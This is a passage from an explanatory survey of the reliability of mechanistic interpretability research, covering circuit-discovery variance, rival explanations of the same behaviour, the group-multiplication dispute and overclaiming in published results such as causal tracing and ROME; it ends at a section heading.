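#### Extreme scores on single prompts

Some IOI prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent. The overall score also depends on when one takes the average. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then calculated a percentage. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging the percentages gives a much higher figure.

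Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that most of the extreme scores are harmless. They found that the worst scores tend to occur on prompts where the model's output changes little between the clean and corrupted versions, and dividing by that small change turns a small difference into a huge percentage. This is a good reason not to read a score of 20,000% as a catastrophic failure. The same explanation does not apply to the finding that the IOI circuit usually disagrees with GPT-2 small on prompts the model gets wrong, because that finding is based on which name ranked higher and involves no division.

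### Sampling noise and prompt wording

A faithfulness score comes from a limited number of prompts, so it would vary somewhat with a different sample of prompts even if every other choice stayed the same. Rai and colleagues estimated this variation for each circuit by drawing two new samples of 200 from its 200 test prompts, allowing repeats, and comparing the circuit's scores on the two. They did this 2,000 times and recorded the difference that only 5% of the pairs exceeded.

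The median uncertainty across 49 sets of prompts was 5.6 percentage points, and the range was 1.3 to 21.9. A gap of five points between two circuits, such as 90% against 85%, could easily be noise. Rai and colleagues excluded one further set, where the full model and the empty circuit scored almost the same and the estimate was about 122 points. These figures understate the total uncertainty because the circuit was held fixed, and another sample of prompts might have produced a different circuit.

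Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured that second kind of variation. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts and repeated the whole circuit search on each. They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their edges.

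Part of the variation in results comes from the model. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of an edge varied between prompts by about half its average size. Faster, commonly used methods estimate these effects from gradients, and with the simplest of these methods, the variation often exceeded the average.

Some of this noise is avoidable. The usual method, EAP-IG, moves the input in steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. It averages the output's sensitivity to an edge across the steps, then multiplies by the total change in that edge's activation. Suppose the sensitivity is 4 in the first of two steps and 0 in the second, and the activation rises by 1, all in the second step. EAP-IG gives the edge a score of 2, although its activation changed only when the output was insensitive to it. Wu and colleagues' alternative, CEAP, weights the sensitivity at each step by the activation change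 in that step, which gives 0. In their tests on four models, circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much with CEAP as with EAP-IG, and often more.

Many of Méloux and colleagues' circuits also matched the full model poorly, which makes their instability less worrying than it would be in good circuits. In the resampling test, the circuits disagreed with the full model's output on 44% of prompts on average. When the researchers varied the settings on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the IOI circuits had between 3 and 12 components and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

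#### One task in different words

Rai and colleagues wrote several versions of each of four tasks and tested whether a circuit found on one version worked on another. They counted a failure only if the loss of faithfulness exceeded the sampling noise. In 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, each version's circuit worked on the other version. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in seven pairs neither did. In one task, the prompt lists objects in boxes and asks what a particular box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on questions about the eighth box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, while a circuit found on questions about the first box had a faithfulness of 0.27 on them.

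For IOI, replacing "Mary" and "John" with "Person X" and "Person Y" made the circuits fail in both directions on all three models, although a reader would probably consider this the same task.

A circuit's high scores on two tasks do not show that a circuit found on one task would work on the other. Rai and colleagues mixed equal numbers of arithmetic prompts and box questions and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, although the circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes. With a cruder search method, the mixed circuit did well on arithmetic but scored only 0.08 on boxes, so the result also depends on the search method.

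The evidence on wording isn't entirely consistent. Wu and colleagues found two groups of templates for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small whose circuits shared almost no edges. Méloux and colleagues found that circuits from paraphrased prompts overlapped by 0.799 on average, well above the average for resampling. However, the paraphrasing average leaves out the subject–verb task, because its prompts were too simple to paraphrase. How far a paraphrase departs from the original probably also matters.

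### One task analysed 15,840 ways

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tests whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would describe its mechanism compatibly. An auditor would expect this of the technical documentation that European law requires for some AI systems. Mahale varied seven of the analyst's choices together, taking every option from existing software, and traced their effect on a written statement. Mahale published the analysis plan and its thresholds before the main run.

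The model was GPT-2 small and the task was IOI. The plan had 18,480 specifications, each a different combination of settings. One of the seven objectives for scoring edges crashed on every run because of a fault in the software library, which left 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of those (52.3%), no circuit met the required threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned it into a short statement about which layers dominate (early, middle or late) and how large the circuit is (sparse, moderate or distributed).

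The main result is the flip rate, the probability that two specifications chosen at random produce different statements. If 60 of 100 specifications gave statement A and 40 gave statement B, the flip rate would be about 48%. Mahale's flip rate was 73.2%, and the maximum with nine possible statements is about 89%.

The most common conclusion, reached by 41.1% of the specifications, was that the behaviour depends on a distributed circuit dominated by early layers. The second most common, at 28.5%, was that it depends on a sparse circuit dominated by late layers. These conclusions contradict each other about where in the model the behaviour mainly happens. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%.

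Mahale proposes a rule for when such evidence is stable enough to file with a regulator. Evidence is "filable" at tolerance α if the most common statement accounts for at least 1 − α of the specifications an analyst could defend. At a tolerance of 20%, the loosest in the plan, the most common statement accounted for 41.1% and fell short of the required 80%. A much vaguer statement, with only two possible versions, reached 72.9% and also failed.

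#### How much of the disagreement is about size

Circuit size explains a large part of these figures. The 7,561 circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 edges, and most were at one extreme or the other. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit has a Jaccard overlap of only 0.1% with it, so a low median overlap doesn't necessarily mean the circuits conflict.

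Circuit size may also explain some of the contradiction between early and late layers. By Mahale's counts, early layers dominated 84% of the distributed circuits and late layers dominated 74% of the sparse ones. In Wang and colleagues' account of IOI, the important heads include Duplicate Token heads in early layers and Name Movers near the output. A strict cut-off could keep the heads at only one end of that mechanism, and a looser one could add those at the other end.

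Among circuits of the same size, the flip rate falls to about 27%. This is still above the 20% threshold for instability that Mahale set in advance, but it averages very different cases. About half of the comparisons are between 10-edge circuits, which flipped 45% of the time, and most of the rest are between 10,000-edge circuits, which never flipped.

The circuits were also more stable than random sets of edges of the same size, which flipped in 42% of pairs. But for circuits of 500 to 2,000 edges, the random sets were more stable. A random set of 1,000 edges, for example, touches all 156 heads and MLPs in the model, so it is stable only because it always leads to the same statement, whatever the model is doing.

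Mahale checked whether two circuits got the same prompts right, as they should if they were interchangeable versions of one mechanism. The circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, barely more than expected by chance given how often each was right (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Kappa stayed below 0.05 at all ten sizes.

The study covers one model and one task. A replication on Pythia-160m was planned but had not been run when Mahale published in August 2026. Specifications were also discarded unevenly across the four metrics. One metric lost 13 of its 3,960 specifications and another lost 78%, so a single metric supplied 52% of the final pool instead of the planned 25%. The grid also gives every combination of settings equal weight, while real analysts tend to copy settings from well-known papers, so the 73.2% is not the probability that two actual research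 teams would disagree.

### Whether agreed defaults would help

A natural response is for researchers to agree on a standard method. Mahale's data show what would happen if they standardized only one of the choices.

| Choice held fixed | Options in the grid | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.2% |
| Metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation value | 7 | 70.1% |
| Objective for scoring edges | 6 | 70.2% |
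| Size threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Corrupted prompts | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

Agreeing on the metric lowers the flip rate most, but still leaves it at three times the threshold. Fixing any other single choice makes little difference. The fall to 27% at equal circuit size suggests that fixing several choices together might lower the rate much more. In this study, circuit size results from the other settings, but a standard could prescribe it directly.

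If all analysts made the same choices, they would get the same circuit, but their agreement would not be evidence that the circuit is right. For example, *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) tests whether two versions of a transformer trained to predict the next step of simple logical proofs, one with most of its weights set to zero, use the same attention heads. The top ten heads in each had an average overlap of 0.666, which looks like good evidence of a shared mechanism.

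Many heads had tied scores, and the software broke ties by taking the heads in numerical order, so it tended to pick the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, with the circuits and scores unchanged, the overlap fell from 0.666 to 0.028. Researchers who all used the original software would have reproduced the 0.666 every time and agreed on a conclusion that depended on how the heads were numbered.

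A universal default also cannot settle choices that determine which question an experiment answers, such as whether to use zero or mean ablation for indirect object identification (IOI). Defaults are more useful for comparing circuit-finding methods, where it matters that everyone runs the same test.

#### Reporting the variation

Researchers can instead leave the choices open and report how much they affect the results. Méloux and colleagues suggest repeating the search on at least 100 resampled datasets and calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 0.8, a threshold they describe as tentative. They also want researchers to vary the settings and disclose when a mechanism appears under only some of them.

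Under Mahale's protocol, analysts list the defensible settings in advance, with a source for each, and publish the program that turns circuits into statements. They then report the share of circuits that yield the most common statement. A regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are correct, but someone would still have to judge the list and the wording, because an analyst could raise the share by listing nearly identical settings or by making the statement so vague that every circuit supports it. Even a high share would show only that the methods give the same result, and methods with a common flaw can give the same wrong result. Separately, several incompatible circuits can pass the same test equally well under one fixed set of choices, and repeated sampling cannot solve that problem.

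Some conclusions survive changes of method. Sheng and Fu compared three ways of preparing a model before a final round of training, ranking them by the share of the model that the resulting circuits used. The ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or changed how the graph represents the queries and keys of attention heads, but it changed when they used a stricter loss limit than in their main setting. They note that a reproducible ranking of sizes does not mean that the circuits contain the same components each time.

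They also removed the components that appeared in a circuit for two-rule proofs but not in the circuits for the corresponding single-rule proofs. In the model with most of its weights set to zero, accuracy on the two-rule proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or above. This is good evidence that the removed components matter more for combining rules than for applying them one at a time, even though another extraction method might have produced a different circuit.

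## When several explanations fit the same behaviour

Several explanations can pass the same test even when an analyst keeps every setting fixed. An explanation is identifiable if it fits the evidence and no incompatible explanation does. The term comes from statistics. Suppose y = (a + b)x, and measurements of x and y show that a + b = 5. The measurements fit a = 2 and b = 3 as well as a = 1 and b = 4, and more measurements of x and y can't show which pair is correct.

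A mechanistic explanation can be unidentifiable in two ways. In underspecification, the evidence is too limited to distinguish between rival accounts, although a better experiment might show which one is right. In overdetermination, the model has several internal pathways that can each produce the behaviour on their own. Several accounts can then be true at once, and it is a mistake to present one pathway as the only mechanism.

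### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for rival explanations in a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network computes XOR and has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

They began with circuits, running every possible subnetwork on its own with all other parts removed. Of these, 85 reproduced XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a perfect circuit as a logic gate, which multiplied the number of explanations. To see why, take a neuron whose activation is the sum of its two inputs:

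| Inputs | Activation | Cut-off at 0.5 | Cut-off at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | false | false |
| 0, 1 | 1 | true | false |
| 1, 0 | 1 | true | false |
| 1, 1 | 2 | true | true |

The neuron is an OR gate with the lower cut-off and an AND gate with the higher one. An interpretation was valid if the gates it assigned to later neurons followed from those it assigned to earlier ones. The perfect circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

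Méloux and colleagues also searched in the other direction, from algorithms to neurons. XOR can be written as (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), or as (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a), and these formulas have different intermediate steps. The researchers listed 56 such formulas and tried two of them on this network. For each, they looked for groups of neurons that could stand for the intermediate steps, and tested each match with interchange interventions, which replace those neurons' values with their values from another input. If a match is right, this should change the network's output exactly as the same swap inside the formula would change the formula's output. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which this happens. The researchers found 159 matches with an accuracy of 100%, including some for each formula.

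The totals overstate the number of distinct explanations. Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that does nothing, and the same formula placed in different neurons counts as a separate explanation. Still, two different formulas passed a demanding causal test without error, so passing the test does not establish which of them the network uses, or whether that question has an answer.

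As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one valid circuit interpretation. The researchers also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. Language models are very different from these networks, but nothing in the results suggests that the problem goes away in larger networks.

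### Pathways that ablation misses

Overdetermination is hard to detect by ablating one component at a time. Suppose pathways A and B each send a signal of 3, and the output is the larger of the two. Removing either one leaves the output at 3, so neither seems to matter, but removing both brings it to 0. An automated search that removes components in sequence will discard whichever pathway it tests first and keep the other as indispensable, so the circuit it returns depends on the order of the tests.

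Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for different circuits that perform indirect object identification (IOI). After finding one, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges. With every other edge set to zero, each circuit picked the right name every time. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, while two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. The researchers conclude that many separate circuits for the task are active in GPT-2 during normal operation.

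Other figures in the same paper make that doubtful. When the researchers removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing, although 93% of the second circuit's edges were still in place. If the second circuit were an independent route to the answer, accuracy should have fallen much less. So although each circuit works in isolation, the two may not work separately inside the full model.

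A search that can switch some 32,000 edges on or off may also assemble a procedure that the full model never uses. The smallest circuit that Chen and colleagues found has three edges, which lead from the input through the first MLP and one late attention head to the output. It picks the right name 86.7% of the time. The head is one of the two that Wang and colleagues classed as Negative Name Movers, which lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. It receives no information for its queries and keys, so it should attend equally to every position and lower the logit of a name that occurs twice by twice as much. This might explain the circuit's success, and it would involve none of the steps in the published account of IOI.

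Single ablations can miss effects that appear only when edges are removed together. In the full model, removing any one of the same three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. If these edges worked only as a chain, removing one should be enough to break it, so in the full model they must also matter through other connections.

#### Dormant pathways

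Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described the opposite problem in 2023, in which an intervention can open a pathway that the model does not normally use. They studied subspace patching, which copies only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. A network with three hidden neurons is enough to show the effect. Neurons 1 and 3 both hold the input x, and neuron 2 is always 0. The output is neuron 3 plus twice neuron 2, so it equals x. Neuron 1 is not connected to the output.

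| Run | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| x = 1, patched from x = 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The patch in the bottom row acts along the direction in which neurons 1 and 2 rise together. Their sum is 1 in one run and 5 in the other, so copying that part of the activation adds 2 to each neuron. The output becomes 5, as if the direction carried x to the output. In normal runs, however, only neuron 3 carries x to the output. The patch uses the difference between the runs in neuron 1, which affects nothing, to activate neuron 2, which is normally inactive but can affect the output. Patching either neuron alone would have no effect on the output.

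In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search, a method that learns such directions from data. They argued that, under the proposed definition of an illusion, explanations that seem perfectly good would also count as illusions. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argued that people can still use the method's explanations to predict and manipulate the model. Both sides have a point in the three-neuron example, because the patch reliably turns a 1 into a 5 but gives a false account of how the network computes its output.

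### When the alignment map does the work

Interchange interventions belong to a general theory of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents this theory as a common language for mechanistic interpretability, and warns against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internals. To apply the theory, researchers need an alignment map, which specifies which part of the network's activations represents each variable in the algorithm. The simplest map picks out individual neurons. Most published work uses linear maps, which can also pick out directions, but the theory allows far more complicated maps.

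Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the map the test becomes nearly empty. Their theorem has five premises:

| Premise | How realistic it is |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends | True of text |
| Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer | Almost certain for transformers with random weights, and roughly true in practice |
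| At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it | Can fail in theory, but seems to hold for language models |
| The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps | Likely for large networks and reasonable algorithms |
| The network solves the task | Usual, since few people try to explain a network that fails |

If all five premises hold, any algorithm that solves the task counts as an abstraction of the network, under the version of the theory that researchers use in practice. The second premise means that the activations at any layer still identify the whole input. A complex enough map could therefore recover the input and compute the value the algorithm's variable should have. By the third premise, it could then select an activation that makes the network produce the required answer. The map would then be running the algorithm,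 with the network used only to store the input and output the result.

The theorem proves only that such a map exists, and researchers might never learn it from a limited amount of data. But Sutter and colleagues did learn such maps in their experiments. They tested Pythia language models on IOI with a simple algorithm whose one internal variable is the order in which the names appear. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm matched a 410-million-parameter model almost perfectly on prompts held out from the map's training, even when the model had random weights and could not do the task. A linear map came close to a perfect match only after the model had been trained.

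The restriction to linear maps was therefore useful, since it distinguished a model that could do the task from one that could not. But it assumes that models store information linearly, and other researchers have found features that are not linear. On a simpler task with a small network, one of the three algorithms stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map, including the flexible ones. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was too small.

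### Different circuits in language models

Two circuits for the same task may look different but still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this on five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt was a string of unrelated words that ended by repeating the first five, and the model had to continue with the sixth. The researchers kept this rule fixed while varying how common the words were in the model's training data, and extracted 75 circuits in total.

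Circuits for rare and common words had different edges, and in the four larger models the circuits for rare words were bigger. The circuits seemed specialised, and an analyst could easily have claimed that rare words had a separate mechanism.

To test whether the edges that appeared in only one frequency band's circuits were specialised, the researchers added them to the edges common to all bands. Specialised edges should help mainly on their own band. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others. Swapping internal states between bands also made almost no difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues use the term "phantom specialisation" for a difference in structure with no matching difference in function. Much of the structural difference was noise from the search. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band overlapped hardly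 more than two from different bands, with Jaccard indices of 0.385 and 0.366.

A null result like this is only convincing if the method can detect real differences. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer, depending on a cue. Separate ablations confirmed that six of the models used different parts of the network for the two rules. The method behind the null result then found that edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

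"One mechanism" is still a little too strong. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rare ones. The researchers attributed this to circuit size. They also treated heads and MLPs as whole units, so they could have missed two mechanisms that use the same components in different ways. That possibility is worth taking seriously because *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that, in five models, circuits made of whole components consisted largely of the same MLP blocks even for different tasks, while circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but inconsistent from one example to the next.

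#### Whether different circuits agree

Mahale comes to the opposite conclusion about circuits for IOI, because their agreement on individual prompts was barely above chance. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models and task | Five Pythia models, copying words | GPT-2 small, IOI |
| What varied | Word frequency and the sample of prompts | Seven of the analyst's settings |
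| Circuit accuracy | 88–96% on average, above 70M parameters | 51–95%, depending on circuit size |
| Prompts on which two circuits agree | 78–93%, above 70M parameters | 60% overall, 52–92% by circuit size |
| Main test | Whether edges from one condition help in another | Agreement beyond chance |

Many of Mahale's circuits performed poorly. Two circuits that are each right 51% of the time are close to guessing at random, so they would agree about as often as chance predicts, whatever their mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose their search settings to keep circuits faithful and held those settings fixed.

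The agreement figures conflict less than they seem to. Two circuits that are each right on 90% of prompts, with unrelated errors, will both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82% by chance. At the accuracies in Bayat Makou and colleagues' study, the same calculation gives 79–92%, almost exactly the agreement they observed. Their circuits may therefore agree no more than chance predicts, like Mahale's. The better evidence for interchangeability is that edges found on one band help on the others, a test Mahale did not run.

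Two circuits that make unrelated errors may still use the same mechanism. Ablating most of a model disturbs what is left, and if that disturbance differs between the circuits, they could fail on different prompts even though they follow the same procedure. Rai and colleagues found that transfer failed between many pairs of versions of the same task, so phantom specialisation in one setting is no reason to assume it in another.

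#### Groups of neurons

In Cammarata's essay on legible neurons, Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but answers "Simba" when 18 neurons are removed. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons are needed for such an effect, and whether different neurons could also produce it. The experiments used three smaller models and two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the film's main character. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those recorded when the model was asked only the first step (in this example, who the main character is, to which the answer is Simba). Yavuz tested all 4,096 possible subsets of the 12 neurons.

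The full group changed the model's preferred answer on 28 of the 32 question-and-model pairs. A few neurons were usually enough, and in 17 of the 28 cases the group contained two non-overlapping subsets that each changed the answer.

Simple addition may account for much of this apparent overdetermination, so the subsets need not be rival mechanisms. The neurons' effects roughly added up, and any subset with a large enough total would change the answer. Suppose that each of 12 neurons lowers the model's preference for "Scar" by 0.5. If the preference starts at 2, any five neurons will reverse it, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If it starts at 4, a reversal takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap. Yavuz's data fit this pattern, with separate subsets in 13 of the 15 cases where the initial preference was below 4 and in 4 of the 13 where it was higher, although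 Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results.

An earlier experiment in the same paper is a clear case of underspecification. On questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons in a small Qwen model to zero cut its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The chosen neurons could carry information about the city, or they could supply a constant signal that every answer needs. Yavuz then replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, and the preference hardly changed. The activations were almost constant across these questions, so the second explanation is better.

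### The group-multiplication dispute

The best-known case of two incompatible explanations concerns small networks trained on group multiplication. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five cards. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the single one that has the same effect as doing both in order.

Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed in 2023 that the networks use representations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to every rearrangement, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their rearrangements. On their account, each network turns its inputs a and b into ρ(a) and ρ(b) and multiplies them to get ρ(ab). It then scores each candidate answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹. The trace is largest when c = ab, because the product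 is then the identity matrix.

They found these matrices in the networks' weights and activations, and the outputs closely followed the predicted scores. Ablations confirmed that the networks depended on these components. This is good evidence that representations are involved, but weaker evidence that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, because a network that computed the same scores in another way could produce similar results.

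In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network neuron by neuron and proposed a different algorithm, based on cosets. A coset is a particular kind of subset of a group, such as the 24 rearrangements that put the first card in third place. Individual neurons responded to which coset an input belonged to, and Stander and colleagues argued that the network combines information about many coset memberships to find the answer. Their interventions on the neurons supported the importance of cosets but did not rule out a role for representations.

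Lan and colleagues point out that both papers had passed peer review and seemed credible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) open *Evaluating Explanations* with the dispute and describe the two mechanisms as mutually inconsistent.

Some of the evidence fits both accounts for a mathematical reason. One representation gives each rearrangement a 5-by-5 matrix of zeros and ones, with a 1 in row 3, column 1 if the first card goes to third place. That entry is 1 for exactly the 24 rearrangements in the coset above. A neuron that fires when the entry is 1 is both reading a matrix entry and testing membership of a coset, so records of when it fires can't show which description is right.

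Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues largely reconciled the two explanations later in 2024. They found that the directions the neurons use form small sets, and that the representation's matrices only shuffle the members of each set. This structure explains why neurons built from representations respond to cosets. They then used their explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for each network, which tests the explanation because a vague or wrong one yields a weak guarantee. For 45% of the networks they trained on the five-card group, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. They could get no useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

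Lan and colleagues say both earlier accounts were partly correct but could not be compared directly because of their methods. The dispute came mostly from underspecification, and closer study helped to resolve it. But the new explanation failed to give a strong guarantee for more than half of the networks, even though each has only 14,400 possible inputs.

### Choosing among the explanations that remain

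Reporting every explanation that fits is the most honest response, but a list of 45,543 would be of little use, and no one can enumerate the circuits of a language model. A practical alternative is to extract many circuits and report what they share. The result depends heavily on how many circuits must contain an edge for it to count as shared. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' largest model, the edges common to all five conditions kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, while those found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of it. Requiring an edge to appear in every circuit is too strict when a model has interchangeable routes, because if half the circuits contain one route and half contain the other, their intersection contains neither.

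Shared edges can also hide real differences between prompts. Rai and colleagues therefore sort prompts into groups that seem to involve similar computation and search for a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms, to be tested by checking whether each group's circuit works on the other groups' prompts.

Preferring the simplest explanation is a natural way to narrow the list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count simplicity among the explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They distinguish three measures of it: the number of things an explanation posits, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. The measures can rank explanations differently. The two formulas for XOR each need three AND or OR gates, but one contains a single NOT and the other contains two, so the first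 is simpler only if NOTs count.

Simplicity can also favour the wrong explanation. The three-edge circuit for IOI has far fewer edges than Wang and colleagues' account, but it probably describes a shortcut that appears only when the rest of the model is switched off. Méloux and colleagues likewise doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an explanation in favour of an entirely different one, and sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

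Two of the other virtues may be more useful. A fruitful explanation correctly predicts data that were not available when someone devised it. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would improve its balance of accuracy and complexity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi write as log(accuracy) − complexity. An account that needs a new exception for every result that doesn't fit scores badly on this. Researchers can use both virtues to detect an explanation fitted to a handful of prompts, but not to choose between explanations that make all the same predictions.

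Another response is to set stricter requirements for each explanation, and some evidence suggests that this narrows the range of explanations that qualify. Chen and colleagues used one search method with two different goals. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 0.064 when the circuits only had to choose the right name and 0.34 when they had to match the model's full output probabilities, although the circuits in the second case were also somewhat larger. In Méloux and colleagues' small networks, the number of explanations fell as the networks learned to compute more logic gates at once, from one up to four, but it generally did not fall to one. Sutter and colleagues' theorem means that adding interventions will not help much if the alignment map is flexible enough to fit them.

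Finally, researchers can stop requiring a unique explanation and ask only for one that supports prediction and control. This is reasonable when the competing explanations agree on everything observable. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where physicists use whichever is more convenient of two formulations that have different basic entities but make identical predictions. This standard is also enough for someone who wants to steer a model and has checked that the steering works.

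An explanation that lets researchers predict and strengthen a behaviour is not enough when rival explanations make different predictions about untested cases. Suppose a model can produce a harmful answer through pathway A or pathway B, and researchers have explained A correctly. They can predict the answer from A's activity and strengthen it by stimulating A, but if they switch off A to prevent the answer, B will still produce it. Anyone who wants to block a behaviour, or to monitor it through one pathway, has to look for other pathways first.

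## From experimental result to published claim

Few people who rely on a mechanistic explanation read the experiments behind it. Most see a sentence in an abstract, a company's blog post or a news report, and that sentence often makes a stronger claim than the result supports. The table gives invented examples of four common changes of wording.

| Change | What an experiment supports | What readers see |
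|---|---|---|
| One prompt becomes a general ability | On the Dallas prompt, the model used a Texas step | The model reasons in several steps |
| A contributing part becomes the cause | Ablating these heads halves the logit difference | These heads produce the answer |
| "Consistent with" becomes "shows" | The activations are consistent with planning | The activations show that the model plans |
| Selected successes become typical cases | The method gave a clear account of 25 prompts out of 100 | The method reveals how the model works |

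A writer can make most of these changes just by deleting a phrase such as "on this prompt" or "out of 100". Anthropic estimated that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. That estimate guards against the last change only if later writers repeat it.

### Where a language model stores a fact

In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues asked where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer relative of GPT-2 small, stores facts. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising. They ran the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". They ran it again with random noise added to the numbers representing "Space Needle" at the input, which made "Seattle" much less likely. Then they repeated the noisy run, restored the activation from the first run at one layer and position, and measured how much of the lost probability returned.

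The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across about 1,000 facts. Restoring a single activation recovered up to 8.7 points, with the largest recovery around layer 15 at the last token of the subject. At that token, restoring the outputs of several consecutive MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

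These numbers concern activations, but where a model stores a fact is a question about its weights. To connect the two, Meng and colleagues treated the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that turns a key k (the pattern for a subject) into a value v (what the model knows about it). They then rewrote one entry with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing):

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)uᵀ, with u scaled so that uᵀk* = 1

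Multiplying W′ by the chosen key k* gives exactly the new value v*, and a suitable choice of u keeps the effect on other keys small. After this edit, the model would say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, even when the question was reworded. Edits in the middle layers generalised best on average, which agreed with the tracing results.

In the abstract of *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues wrote that their results "confirm an important role for mid-layer feed-forward modules" (MLPs) in storing facts. A successful edit is consistent with storage at that layer but doesn't confirm it, because the formula doesn't require W to have held the old fact. An edit could write "Rome" into a layer that had contributed nothing about Paris and outweigh what the other layers supply.

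In 2023, Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal and colleagues tested whether tracing results predict where a fact is easy to edit, mainly using GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, and facts are easiest to edit where they are stored, then a fact with a large tracing effect at some layer should be easier to edit there than a fact with a small one. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was close to zero. The choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing effect did, and adding the tracing effect to the prediction hardly improved it. They also tried several variants of the editing problem. Tracing had some predictive value in the variant that most resembled it, where the edit had to restore the original answer on a noisy prompt, but still much less than the choice of layer.

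The original measurements still hold, and ROME still edits facts, but the inference from one to the other failed. Several layers may each hold part of a fact, or tracing may pick out where information about the subject passes through on its way to the output. Either would explain why restoring one layer helps and why editing a different one works just as well. The 2022 experiments still support the claim that restoring these activations brings back part of the answer, but neither showed that the model stores the fact there.

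### J-space in the paper and in the company's post

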